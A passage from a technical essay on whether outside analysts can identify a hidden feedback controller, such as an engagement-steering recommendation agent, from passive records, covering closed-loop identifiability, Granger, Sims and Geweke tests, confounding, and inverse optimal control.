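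Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković's *Informative data* gives a short proof that generalises the argument with c. Write the controller as K = X/Y, where X collects the weights on the gaps and Y those on the controller's own actions. Two models that make identical predictions can differ only by TX in their weights on past usage and by TY in their weights on past actions, where T is a polynomial that plays the role of c. If any nonzero T would make either TX or TY too long for the model, T must be zero and no rival exists.

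Gevers and colleagues illustrate the theorem with this environment:

y(t) = 0.7 y(t−1) + 0.3 u(t−1) + 0.12 u(t−2) + e(t) − 0.5 e(t−1)

Here n_a = 1 and n_b = 2. The example covers two controllers, written using q, which shifts time forward one step, so 1/q shifts it back one step.

| Controller K | The rule, with the setpoint at zero | n_x, n_y | Maximum | Probe needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − 0.175/q)/(1 − 1/q) | u(t) = u(t−1) − y(t) + 0.175 y(t−1) | 1, 1 | 0 | No |
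| 0.25/(1 − 1/q) | u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.25 y(t) | 0, 1 | −1 | Yes |

Both controllers integrate, but the first also uses the previous value of y. This extra term is enough for the records to determine all four unknown coefficients, as simulations with 100,000 samples confirmed.

The second controller leaves a limited family of rival models. Its rule makes u(t−1) − u(t−2) + 0.25 y(t−1) equal to zero, so the rivals have action effects of 0.3 + c after one step and 0.12 − c after two. These effects always add up to 0.42, so the action has some effect in every rival model. An investigator could therefore tell that the actions influence y without being able to identify the model. This is not possible with the proportional recommendation agent.

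### How much outside variation makes up the shortfall

When the condition fails, a probe is needed, and the theorem also specifies how varied it must be. Engineers measure this variety by the signal's richness, or order of persistent excitation. A signal has order n if every weighted sum of n successive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is non-zero at some point. A non-zero constant has order 1 but not order 2, because subtracting one value from the next always gives zero. A sine wave generally has order 2, and white noise has every order.

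The required order of excitation is the smaller of n_a − n_x and n_b − n_y. Gevers and colleagues supply this excitation through the setpoint, which serves as a probe because it moves the action independently of y. For their second controller, the required order is 1, and a constant setpoint of 1 was enough in the simulation.

The original recommendation agent also has a shortfall of 1, so a constant nonzero setpoint seems to be enough there too. Suppose the setpoint is 45 minutes, or r = 5. The agent's rule becomes u(t) = 6 − 1.2 y(t), and usage averages 44.3 minutes. The rival model, in which the content has no effect, now fits only if users would settle at 44.3 minutes without the agent. An analyst who knows they would settle at 40 can reject it. The theorem's model contains no unknown constant, so it implicitly assumes this knowledge. An outsider who has never seen the app without the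 agent would have to estimate the baseline as well, and the rival would fit again.

Delay can substitute for complexity in the controller. If gripping content took two days to affect usage, a rival model would have to replace its effect with an effect of usage two days earlier. A model with a one-day memory can't include such an effect, provided that the analyst knows about the delay. Gustavsson and colleagues' condition for models of this kind already accounts for delay as a substitute for complexity. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the exceptional cancellations that Gevers and colleagues set aside. Data that meet its condition are guaranteed to be informative, but data that don't may be informative too.

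Estimates can still be imprecise when such a condition is met. In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang study the standard industrial controller, PID, which responds to the current gap between the target and the measured output, the gap's running total and its rate of change. They report that this controller is too simple for a process to be identified from routine records alone, but that long delays or fast sampling can make up for this. Fast sampling helps because the same delay then covers more steps.

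Shardt and Huang simulated a heated tank with a delay of 30 seconds and a time constant of 200 seconds, which describes how quickly the tank responds to heating. Estimates of the time constant had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds when the setpoint changed once, halfway through a run, compared with 90 seconds when it didn't change. The 90-second figure excludes estimates above 400 seconds, which occurred only in runs without a change and which they discarded. Runs without a change gave accurate estimates only when the samples were no more than 30 seconds apart.

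### The assumption that the data cannot check

The two-day agent seemed to give itself away, but only because the analyst assumed that users have a one-day memory. Setting c = −0.5 in its equation gives

y(t) = 0.6 y(t−1) − 0.3 y(t−2) + e(t)

Suppose the true environment is this one, where the content has no effect and usage depends on the last two days. An analyst who fits the one-day model will get a single best answer, with a habit share of 0.9 and an action effect of 0.5. The prediction errors will equal the true disturbances, so no check of the fit will reveal a problem. Testing the model on later records won't reveal one either, as long as the agent keeps the same rule. The analyst will wrongly report that a controller is correcting deviations.

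Gustavsson and colleagues prove that, for any linear, fixed and noise-free controller, adding any multiple of the controller's equation to the environment's equation leaves the records unchanged. This includes multiples that reach further into the past. Testing identifiability therefore requires knowing the system's true order, meaning how many past values its equation contains. An analyst cannot learn the order from the data, and so cannot establish after the experiment that the system was identifiable.

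The later definitions don't mention a true system, but the difficulty remains. Using their second controller and the constant setpoint, Gevers and colleagues fitted a model with six coefficients, more than the same environment required. The data no longer determined all six, and a sine-wave setpoint was necessary. They conclude that the required richness depends on the analyst's model and not on the true system. The same passive records can therefore be informative if the analyst chooses a short model but uninformative with a longer one.

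Anyone who claims to have identified a hidden controller this way should therefore state the limit they assume on the environment. Physics often supplies one for a chemical tank, but a limit is much harder to defend for the users of an app, because weekly routines alone could make today's usage depend on usage seven days ago. An agent that computes its action only from usage, and not from its own earlier actions, would then have to look back at least seven days to satisfy the theorem.

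### Policies that are nonlinear or partly random

The theorem assumes a linear controller that follows a fixed rule without noise. An AI system is likely to violate this assumption, which can help the investigator. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, for linear models of the environment, identifiability can fail only if some linear, fixed and noise-free relationship ties the actions to y. They also cite Fisher, who found that identifiability required a nonlinear control law for one class of noise-free systems.

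Suppose the recommendation agent does nothing while usage is within two minutes of the baseline, and responds with its usual −1.2 times the deviation beyond that. No single value of c then fits both kinds of day. After a day within two minutes of the baseline, 0.9 of the deviation carries over, which is the effect of the users' habit alone. After a day with a larger deviation, only 0.3 carries over, and we can calculate b from the difference.

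This reasoning assumes that the users are linear even though the agent is not. Small departures from routine may persist while large ones, such as a holiday binge, fade quickly without the agent's help. Such users could carry over 0.9 of small deviations and 0.3 of large ones even if the agent's content had no effect. More generally, suppose a policy's action is an exact function g(y) of current usage y. An environment that follows 0.9y + 0.5g(y), with no action effect, produces the same records as one that follows 0.9y plus 0.5 times the action. The agent's nonlinearity therefore helps only if the analyst can rule out matching nonlinearity in the users.

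Recent methods for nonlinear systems do not solve this problem. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states that fitting a model directly to closed-loop data may fail to recover the true system even with infinite data, because feedback makes measurement noise affect the action as well as the output. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) assumes a known controller and a varying input that the experimenter designs, neither of which is available to an outsider with passive records.

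Randomness in the policy is more useful, because it keeps usage from exactly determining the action, however much memory the environment has. Recommenders often explore, and language models usually pick each word partly at random. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, study the case closest to that of an outside analyst, in which the controller is unknown and nobody can apply a measurable probe. They prove that the records determine both the environment and the controller if each has its own noise, the two noises are uncorrelated, and there is a delay somewhere in the loop. The analyst does not need to record the noise in the action separately.

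The precision of the estimate still depends on how much the agent's action varies by chance. If the chance variation has a standard deviation of 1, about as much as the action varies in response to usage, a year of daily records gives an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.05. If the standard deviation is a tenth as large, the standard error is about 0.5, as large as b itself.

A system that is still learning may have to create such variation. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) shows that an optimal policy can be uninformative about the system it controls, for the same reason that the recommendation agent's records are. A learner in that position needs to explore significantly, which worsens its performance. Once its developers freeze the policy and switch exploration off, its performance no longer suffers, but new records lack the evidence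 that exploration provided.

### Foresight, missing delays and changing behaviour

Variation that looks random may come from something the agent knows and the analyst does not. Suppose half of the disturbance's variance comes from holidays, which the agent sees in a calendar a day ahead, and the agent adjusts its content to cancel their effect exactly. Its actions then vary in a way that past usage does not explain, as if they contained a probe. But usage follows y(t) = 0.3 y(t−1) plus the rest of the disturbance, and the actions do not help predict it. As data accumulate, the analyst's estimates settle at 0.3 for habit and 0 for the action effect, which is the rival explanation from the original example, and the analyst becomes more confident of a false answer.

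Adding the calendar to the records removes the false certainty, but it also makes the action an exact function of recorded signals again. A family of rival explanations therefore fits the records equally well, including one in which neither holidays nor content affects usage. To rule that one out, the investigator would need to know from another source that holidays affect usage.

A milder problem arises if the agent and its users respond to the same day's news. The environment's disturbance then also affects the agent's action, which Anderson and Gevers call one-sided correlation. Under further conditions, the records still determine the environment but no longer the controller, because a response to usage can look the same as a response to the news that affected usage.

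Anderson and Gevers also show that analysts can sometimes check from the records whether the two noises are uncorrelated, but not whether the loop contains a delay. Compiling the data can hide a real delay. If an agent adjusts its feed every few minutes and users respond within the hour, daily averages show the action and response on the same day. A method that wrongly assumes the action comes first then returns the same mixture of b and −1/K as the naive frequency estimate.

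The remaining assumption is that behaviour stays fixed. A new version of the agent with a different gain K can help, because each version supplies its own equation for the habit share a and the action effect b. If the carried-over share is 0.3 with K = 1.2 and 0.6 with K = 0.6, solving the two equations gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. This works only if the users stayed the same. If their habit share fell from 0.9 to 0.8 between the two versions, the second carried-over share would be 0.5, and the same calculation would give a = 0.7 and b = 0.33, which are wrong for both versions.

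## Can passive records show that feedback is present at all?

An investigator who cannot separate the agent's contribution from the users' might ask only whether usage and the agent's actions influence each other. Gustavsson and colleagues list this as a separate problem from identification. Economists and control engineers have developed several tests for it, often for pairs of series such as advertising and consumer spending, where nobody can switch one off to see what happens to the other.

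### Granger's prediction test

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined causality through prediction. One series causes another if its past improves the best prediction of the other, even when the predictor already uses all other information in the universe. Feedback means that this holds in both directions. Since nobody has all the information in the universe, Granger replaces it with a chosen set of series, and the answer is then relative to that set. The usual procedure has four steps:

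1. Predict today's y from its own past values, and note the variance of the errors.
2. Add past values of u to the prediction and note the variance again.
3. Check whether the drop is larger than chance would produce. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) describes the standard check, which compares the two sums of squared errors, given the length of the record.
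4. Swap y and u and repeat.

In the running example with v = 0, predicting today's usage from past usage alone gives an error variance of 1. Past actions are −1.2 times past usage, so adding them leaves the variance at 1, even though the actions do all the correcting. Adding past usage doesn't improve predictions of the agent's actions either, because its past actions already contain the same information. A loop that removes two thirds of what habit would carry over therefore shows no Granger causality in either direction.

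Now let v vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. Usage follows

y(t) = 0.3 y(t−1) + 0.5 v(t−1) + e(t)

If we predict usage from past usage alone, the error variance is 1 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 1.0025. If we also use past actions, we can recover v(t−1), and the variance falls to 1. This reduces the typical error by less than a tenth of a second of app time.

Detecting such a small gain takes a long record. After N days, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 10/√N. For an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance threshold, the true value of 0.5 has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires about 3,100 days, or eight and a half years. An analyst who doesn't know which past day matters and tests the last seven actions together needs nearly sixteen years. If v had a standard deviation of 1, the variance would fall from 1.25 to 1, and about a month of data would be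 enough.

Adding terms always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) recommend judging the models by how well they forecast new data. With v at 0.1, until the record exceeds about 400 days, the error in estimating the extra coefficient reduces forecast accuracy by more than the coefficient improves it. Repeating the test on many stretches of the record does not remove the need for a long record. Estima's *(Granger) Causality*, a page from the manual of a statistics package, describes a simulated example with no causality, in which the results for different stretches range from "solidly 'significant'" to almost zero.

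### Sims's test

Christopher Sims turned the question round. If the agent reacts to usage, its future actions contain information about today's usage. To test for reaction, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Regress y on past, present and future values of u.
2. Test whether the coefficients on the future values are all zero. If they are not, y influences u.
3. Swap y and u to test whether actions influence usage.

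Sims proved that his test and Granger's always agree for linear predictions and unlimited data. They also agree in the running example. With v = 0, today's action already gives today's usage exactly, so future actions add nothing. With v = 0.1, all past and present usage leaves a variance of 0.01 in today's action unexplained, and tomorrow's usage reduces it to 0.009975, the same reduction of a quarter of one percent as before.

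The two tests differ in practice. According to Estima, analysts rarely use Sims's version because it too often indicates causality when there is none. A later variant by Geweke, Meese and Dent adds past values of the dependent variable to correct this.

The equivalence also fails for nonlinear prediction. Chamberlain (1981), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, gives a counterexample that can be adapted to an AI system. Suppose usage is above or below normal each day like a fair coin toss, and the agent shows gripping content whenever the previous two days were alike. The previous two days together completely determine the agent's action. But each single day's usage is independent of all the agent's actions, so neither a Sims test that considers one day at a time nor a linear Granger test detects the feedback. AI systems often respond to patterns of this kind, so a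 negative result from a linear test is only weak evidence that feedback is absent.

A wrong functional form can also produce false positives. Chamberlain notes that if the true relationship is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the other series may help only by making up for the approximation error.

### Geweke's measure of feedback

John Geweke replaced the yes-or-no answer with amounts that add up. *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (2015) gives the formulas. The analyst first predicts each series from its own past, then from both pasts, and calculates three numbers:

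- from actions to usage: the logarithm of the ratio between the error variance of y without past actions and with them;
- from usage to actions: the same ratio for u;
- same-day: −ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the errors that remain in y and u after both pasts have been used.

Their sum measures the total linear dependence between the two series. The table compares the running example with the rival explanation from the previous section, in which content has no effect and habit carries over only 0.3 of a deviation.

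| Standard deviation of v | Does content affect usage? | Actions to usage | Usage to actions | Same-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | No | 0 | 0.0006 | 4.98 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

When v is small, almost all the dependence is in the same-day column, which is identical whether or not content works. Same-day dependence also has no direction. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) shows that a model with a same-time link between two series can be equivalent to one with correlated noises and no such link. The tutorial *Granger Causality* attributes this component to factors that may lie outside both series. Here it comes from the agent's reaction to the day's usage, which is what the investigator is looking for.

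### Feedback-free pairs of series

Control engineers approached the problem by modelling the series y and u jointly, as outputs of one system driven by random shocks. The running example has two kinds of shock, e and v, and each produces its own pattern in the data.

| Shock of size 1 on day 0 | Usage on days 0, 1, 2 | Action on days 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In e | 1, 0.3, 0.09 | −1.2, −0.36, −0.108 |
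| In v | 0, 0.5, 0.15 | 1, −0.6, −0.18 |

Anderson and Gevers show how to recover both halves of the loop from such a representation. After a shock in e, the action is −1.2 times usage on every day, which gives the agent's rule. After a shock in v, usage first changes by 0.5, which is the value of b. If v = 0, the second row is missing and there is no evidence about b.

The records do not separate the shocks. An analyst who predicts each series from the past values of both gets two correlated streams of errors, which here are e(t) in usage and −1.2 e(t) + v(t) in the action. To separate the shocks, the analyst has to assume that the day's usage affects the agent's action that day and not the other way round.

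Caines and Chan (1975), in *Feedback between stationary stochastic processes*, avoided this choice by defining feedback through a standard, "canonical" form of the joint representation, which leaves the errors unsplit. To test for feedback from y to u, one fits the joint model, puts it into canonical form and checks whether the errors in y enter later values of u. If they never do, there is no feedback. Caines (1976), in *Weak and strong feedback free processes*, called this the weak definition and introduced a strong one, which also requires the errors in y and u to be uncorrelated with each other.

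The difference matters for agents that react quickly. Suppose the app's users have no habits, so that

y(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = −1.2 y(t) + v(t)

This loop is closed, with the same K and b as before. But substituting the first equation into the second gives u(t) = −0.6 u(t−1) − 1.2 e(t) + v(t), so once past actions are known, past usage doesn't help predict the action. There is therefore no feedback from usage to actions under the weak definition, but there is under the strong one, because the −1.2 e(t) term makes the errors correlated.

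*On Jointly Stationary Feedback-Free Stochastic Processes* (Gevers and Anderson, 1982) gives a further reason to prefer the strong definition. Many models can produce the same records, and under the weak definition, whether feedback counts as present may depend on which model the analyst chooses. In one of the paper's examples, there is no path from either series to the other, only correlated noise, yet the canonical form shows an influence from y to u. Under the strong definition, all models of a comparable form agree except in special cases where parts of the system exactly cancel. In one such case, a pair of series that counts as feedback-free could equally have come from a system with a feedback path and correlated noises.

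### The residual test

Gevers and Anderson draw on Caines for a theorem that makes the strong definition equivalent to a condition that is simple to check. There is no feedback from y to u if and only if the errors in predicting y are uncorrelated with u at all times. The test follows directly:

1. Fit a model that predicts y from past values of y and u.
2. Keep the residuals, meaning the part of each day's usage that the model failed to predict.
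3. Correlate the residuals with the action on the same day and on later days. Correlations with earlier actions are zero by construction.
4. If any correlation is clearly different from zero, conclude that the actions respond to usage.

In the running example with v = 0, the first step cannot determine the coefficients, but every set that fits equally well leaves the same residuals, e(t). Their correlation with the same day's action is about −0.95. With the next day's action it is −0.29, and with the action after that −0.09. If the agent ignored usage and varied its content at random, all of these would be zero apart from chance. A few weeks of records would be enough to tell the difference, whereas Granger's test would find nothing however long it ran. (The theorem formally assumes some independent variation in both series, so v = 0 falls outside it, but at a standard deviation of 0.1, which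 the theorem does cover, the same-day correlation is still −0.95.)

Under the rival explanation, in which content has no effect, the correlations with v = 0 are also −0.95, −0.29 and −0.09, because the residuals are again e(t) and the agent again responds with −1.2 times usage. So the test shows that the agent reacts to usage, but not that its actions correct usage. Establishing a closed loop also requires a positive Granger or Sims result from actions to usage, which is possible only if the action varies independently of usage.

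Finding that the residuals are uncorrelated with all the actions is also useful. Gevers and Anderson note that a prediction-error fit can then identify how the actions affect y, because there is no feedback to bias it. With a finite record, the correlations will never be exactly zero, and we need further assumptions to conclude from nearly feedback-free data that the underlying system is nearly feedback-free.

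### Hidden common causes

All these tests assume that the noise in usage and the noise in the agent's actions are independent. A holiday can violate this. Let h(t) measure how many users are on holiday, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and suppose 0.8 of it carries over from each day to the next. People on holiday use the app more. The agent ignores usage but reads a calendar, and shows calmer content when many people are off work:

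y(t) = h(t) + e(t)

u(t) = −h(t) + v(t)

Here e and v are independent and each have variance 1. Content has no effect on usage, so K and b are both zero. Yet including past actions cuts the error variance of predicted usage from 1.60 to 1.52, because they also indicate how many people are on holiday. Past usage improves the prediction of actions by exactly the same amount. The residual test gives a same-day correlation of −0.30, which would be easy to distinguish from chance with a year of records. The false gain in prediction is about 5%, twenty times the true gain in the real loop with v at 0.1.

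The signs of these relationships offer some protection against a false finding of corrective feedback. Calm content and high usage each seem to follow the other, so the apparent loop is self-reinforcing rather than correcting. But if busy and quiet days tended to alternate, so that h carried over from one day to the next with a coefficient of −0.8, every figure above would be the same and the apparent loop would be correcting. If holidays were unpredictable and lasted one day, only the same-day correlation of −0.5 would remain.

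Granger gives a similar example in which a hidden series reaches one recorded series a step before the other, so the earlier one appears to cause the later one. Adding the hidden series to the records solves this, but while an outsider can add public holidays, they can hardly add everything an AI system might take into account. Comparing users can also mislead. If lonely people use the app more and the agent has inferred from their profiles who is lonely, its future actions will help to predict present usage even if it never looks at usage. Chamberlain describes this problem for any unmeasured trait that stays constant over time.

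Adding more series makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose gripping content raises the number of sessions on the first day and total time only on the second. If the records include sessions, past content may not improve a prediction of total time one day ahead, even though it still improves a prediction two days ahead. Estima therefore warns that when there are three or more variables, a one-step test on a single variable means little.

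Leamer (1985) asked whether regressions of this kind can support causal conclusions without prior theory, and answered "quite clearly no". He allowed one exception, a direct test of a change to the system. For the recommendation agent, that theory would have to include a reason to believe that nothing outside the records drives both content and usage.

### Slow sampling and same-day reactions

Records also have to be frequent enough to capture deviations before the loop corrects them. With weekly snapshots of usage and action, only 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002, of a deviation remains from one snapshot to the next. If v has a standard deviation of 1, daily records reveal the action's effect in about a month, while weekly snapshots would take more than a million years. The same-day correlation between u and y would still be visible in weekly snapshots, but the order of events needed to determine its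 direction would not.

Sampling too slowly can also make a one-way mechanism look like a feedback loop, as Granger pointed out. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) credits Tiao and Wei with showing that adding up or averaging data over longer periods can have the same effect, because delayed effects visible in the fine-grained data then appear as associations within the same period. But *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) analyses a one-way process in which no sampling interval produces a false influence in the other direction.

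*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) compared the standard test with two alternatives on simulations of a one-way process, using series of 2,000 points made by skipping or averaging over the original observations. The alternatives produced no false causality. One of them, net Granger causality, subtracts the score in one direction from the score in the other. It works well for finding the dominant direction but poorly for finding loops, because the two scores in a loop may be similar. In the running example with v at 1, the scores are 0.22 and 0.20, a difference of only 0.02.

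Reactions within one time step cause trouble even at the right sampling rate. Suppose an agent picks each morning's content at random, with a variance of 1, and users respond by the evening:

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.5 u(t) + e(t)

Although the agent does not react to anything, a model that predicts usage from earlier days leaves 0.5 u(t) + e(t) in its residuals, which correlate with the same day's action at 0.45. Gevers and Anderson rule this case out by requiring a delay between u and y. They remark that without a delay, the action is partly predictable from y, which "in a perverse sense" resembles feedback. An investigator can interpret the same-day correlation as a reaction only if they know whether the action or the usage came first. Time stamps on individual recommendations and sessions could show that order, which is lost in daily totals.

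### Errors in the recorded usage

An outsider may have to estimate usage from a panel of volunteers, while the agent works from the company's exact logs. In the running example with v = 0, if the outsider's figures contain an independent error with a standard deviation of half a minute, the agent's past actions reveal past usage more accurately than those figures do. Adding the actions to the prediction reduces the error variance from 1.268 to 1.25, and a year and a half of records would probably make that gain statistically significant. The same gain would appear under the rival in which content has no effect, so the outsider could wrongly conclude that the actions influence usage.

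Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) give general conditions under which added noise creates false Granger causality of this kind, and prove that small noise causes only small distortions. But here the false gain of 1.4% is nearly six times the true gain that the actions produce when v has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the outsider has exact figures. An investigator who relies on a prediction test therefore needs usage figures as accurate as the agent's own, or a good estimate of how much less accurate they are.

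## What can be learned about the setpoint, and what if the actions are not recorded?

Records that show an agent reacting to usage usually also show the level it reacts around. For example, the earlier recommendation agent with a setpoint of 45 minutes (r = 5) and no probe follows the rule u(t) = 6 − 1.2 y(t). If an analyst plots each day's action against that day's usage, every point lies on one straight line. The slope gives K = 1.2, and the line crosses zero action at the setpoint, y = 5. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the content affects usage, so these records can reveal r even when they don't determine the action effect b.

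Chance variation in the action only adds scatter around the line. If v has a standard deviation of 1, the setpoint can be estimated from a year of daily records with a standard error of about 0.05 minutes (three seconds).

### Why usage does not settle at the setpoint

An analyst who took average usage as the setpoint would get 44.3 minutes instead of 45, because usage settles at 0.857 r. Left alone, users lose a tenth of their excess each day, so holding them at 45 minutes would take a constant action of one unit. But this agent does nothing when usage is at the setpoint, so usage settles 0.71 minutes below it, where the agent's response is the 0.86 units needed to keep it there. A higher gain K narrows this gap without closing it. Even as K approaches 3.8, where the loop becomes unstable, usage settles below 95% of r.

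The textbook chapter *PID Control* describes a simple remedy, which is to add a constant, called a bias, to the action. With the right bias, usage settles exactly at the setpoint, though only for one set of conditions. A possible bias makes the straight line ambiguous to an outsider. The line u = 6 − 1.2 y could also come from an agent with a setpoint of 40 minutes and a bias of 6, meaning that its default feed is unusually gripping. If the company later changed only the gain, the old and new lines would cross at the true setpoint. A constant error in the agent's own measurements is harder to separate from the setpoint. An agent that overcounts usage by two minutes and aims for 47 behaves exactly like one that counts correctly and aims for 45.

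Integral action, a response to the accumulated total of past gaps, removes the steady error. Suppose the agent adds 0.12 times this running total to its usual response. As long as usage stays below 45 minutes, the total keeps growing and so does the action, so the loop can come to rest only when the gap is zero. The total then supplies the one unit of action that holds usage at 45, and it also makes up for any bias. The analyst can recover r from day-to-day changes in the action, which follow

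u(t) − u(t−1) = 0.12 r − 1.32 y(t) + 1.2 y(t−1)

Average usage equals the setpoint for an integrating agent, but you can't tell from the average alone which kind of agent produced it. An average of 44.3 minutes is equally consistent with an integrating agent whose setpoint is 44.3 minutes and a proportional agent whose setpoint is 45.

### Setpoints that change or differ between users

If the setpoint varies independently from day to day, the variation acts as a probe, and the straight-line fit still returns K and the average r. Slow changes bias the fit because usage follows them. When r is high, usage and gripping content are both high, which counteracts the negative slope the fit is meant to measure. If r drifts slowly with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the two effects cancel, and the correlation between action and usage is zero. With larger drifts, the slope becomes positive, and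 the agent appears to reinforce deviations.

Kennaway found the same reversal in a variant of his simulation. When the setpoint r varied as much as the disturbance, the correlation between the action and the controlled variable rose from about zero to 0.72, although the controller was unchanged. An analyst who knows when r changes, such as at weekends, can fit a separate line to each period. This is not possible if r depends on something outside the records or shifts gradually as the agent learns.

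Differences between individuals cause a similar reversal, which physiologists have tried to use as a test for setpoints. The hormone erythropoietin raises haemoglobin, and the body releases more of it when haemoglobin falls, so within one person the two move in opposite directions. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* (Fitzgerald, Grote Beverborg and colleagues, 2019) argues that the correlation across people should be positive if each person has their own setpoint, because someone with a higher setpoint needs more of the hormone to maintain it. None of the twelve published correlations it examined was significantly positive. Its new analyses of people with normal haemoglobin found correlations of −0.08 in 2,417 men and −0.12 in 2,592 women. The paper concludes that individuals do not have setpoints for haemoglobin.

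The running example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose each user has their own agent, setpoint and natural level of use, and that setpoints are unrelated to natural levels. If the agents integrate, the correlation between users' average action and average usage is positive whenever setpoints differ, as Fitzgerald and colleagues expect. If the agents are proportional, the correlation becomes negative when the variance of natural levels is more than six times that of setpoints. It is also negative if all users share one setpoint, because heavy users then get duller feeds. So a negative correlation is evidence against setpoints that differ widely between people, but not against setpoints in general.

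### When the records contain only usage

Outsiders can often measure how long people use an app, for example with a panel of volunteers, without seeing what the agent did. With the setpoint r = 5, usage follows y(t) = 0.3 y(t−1) + 3 + e(t). The analyst then has only two numbers, 0.3 and 3, from which to work out four unknowns: the users' habits, the action effect, the gain and the setpoint.

Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, ask whether it helps to assume that the controller is optimal. Their intended application is neuroscience, where researchers record brain activity without knowing the system or its controller. In their model, the controller chooses actions that minimise the long-run average of Q y² + R u², where Q is the weight on deviations (y) and R the weight on actions (u).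 The observer sees only noisy measurements of the state, which here is usage. If the system runs indefinitely, fitting this model is equivalent to fitting one with no controller. The records determine only the combined dynamics, here the carried-over share of 0.3, and not the separate contributions of habit and control.

The following combinations all produce that share with r = 0, b = 0.5 and R = 1.

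| Share carried over by habit | Gain K | Price of a deviation, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 5.84 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.68 |

In the top row, deviations carry no penalty, the agent does nothing, and usage settles by itself. In the bottom row, usage would grow without limit if the agent stopped acting. The analyst also doesn't know b, so each row represents many more combinations.

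Noisy measurements of the actions help if the analyst already knows b. The analyst can estimate K from them and then calculate the habit share as 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9. Without b, the analyst cannot tell apart the rival explanations that arise whenever the action is an exact multiple of usage.

A known end date also helps. If the agent's task ends on a fixed day, its last actions have less time to pay off, so an optimal agent eases off near the end. With Q = 5.84 and the final day weighted like any other, the gain falls from 1.20 to 1.19 and then 1.07 for the last two actions, and the carried-over share rises to 0.306 and then 0.366. Geadah and colleagues show how to use such changes. Reduced to one variable, their algebra gives the habit share from usage alone:

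1/0.306 − 1/0.366 + 0.366 ≈ 0.9

This calculation magnifies small errors. An analyst would need roughly 17,000 observed endings to estimate the habit share with a standard error of 0.1. That may be feasible for budget-pacing software, which reaches the end of its spending period every day in many campaigns, but a recommender has no end date.

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, analyse the easier case in which the observer records actions as well as states. The agent's gain changes over time, which serves the same purpose as having two versions of the agent with different gains. They prove that enough variation in the gain determines the habit, the action effect and the relative weights in the cost function, if the final-day weight is a known multiple of the everyday one. Their error bounds worsen rapidly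 as the variation shrinks.

Analysts can also work without a record of the actions if someone discloses the gains. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (Woo, 2026) studies leveraged funds, whose rules require them to trade when prices change, which moves prices further. The funds publish their assets and leverage, and Woo uses these to calculate how strongly they respond each day. If the strength of the response varies for reasons unrelated to the market's other disturbances, analysts can identify the feedback from price records. If it stays constant, the records fit a continuum of explanations. A platform that published its agent's gain with every update would give outsiders similar information.

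### What the behaviour says about the objective

Inverse optimal control is the attempt to infer a cost function from the behaviour that minimises it. It can never recover the absolute sizes of Q and R, because doubling both leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. For the recommendation agent, the ratio Q/R is also uncertain because it depends on b. A gain of 1.2 implies a Q/R of 13.1 if b is 0.25, 5.84 if b is 0.5 and 3.4 if b is 0.75, each combined with the habit share that fits the records. If b is zero, no cost function of this form makes a gain of 1.2 optimal, because acting would add to the cost and have no effect. An analyst who assumes that the agent is optimal therefore also assumes that its content has an effect.

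The form of the cost function is another assumption. Geadah and colleagues exclude terms that multiply usage by action. If the analyst allows them, the rule u = −1.2 y minimises (u + 1.2 y)² as well as 5.84 y² + u². The first cost places no value on steady usage and penalises only departures from the rule. Both costs predict the same behaviour until the environment changes, so the analyst can't distinguish them from the records. If b became −0.5, an agent that re-optimised for 5.84 y² + u² would reverse its gain to −1.2, whereas one that minimised (u + 1.2 y)² would keep it at 1.2.

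Even the inferred setpoint depends on the assumed form. An agent that minimises the long-run average of 5.84 (y − d)² + u², where d is its target, takes account of the constant push needed to hold usage up. If d is 44.32 minutes, it follows u = 6 − 1.2 y, the same rule as a proportional agent with a setpoint of 45 minutes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) give conditions for recovering a target and the cost weights together in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*. The analyst must record states and actions, and know the system's dynamics and the length of the task. Even then, the analyst can recover targets only for variables that the cost function weighs. If an agent is indifferent to the number of sessions, its behaviour cannot reveal a target for that number.

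With several variables, many different costs can explain the agent's behaviour, even when the analyst knows the dynamics and the controller perfectly. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) describes the whole set of quadratic costs that lead to the same feedback rule. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) points out that a good estimate of the gain is enough to predict behaviour, even if the cost is wrong. This holds as long as the system and its task stay the same. The analyst can therefore use the records to describe what the agent does at each level of usage, but needs further evidence to identify its goal.

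### Active regulation or a passive return to balance?

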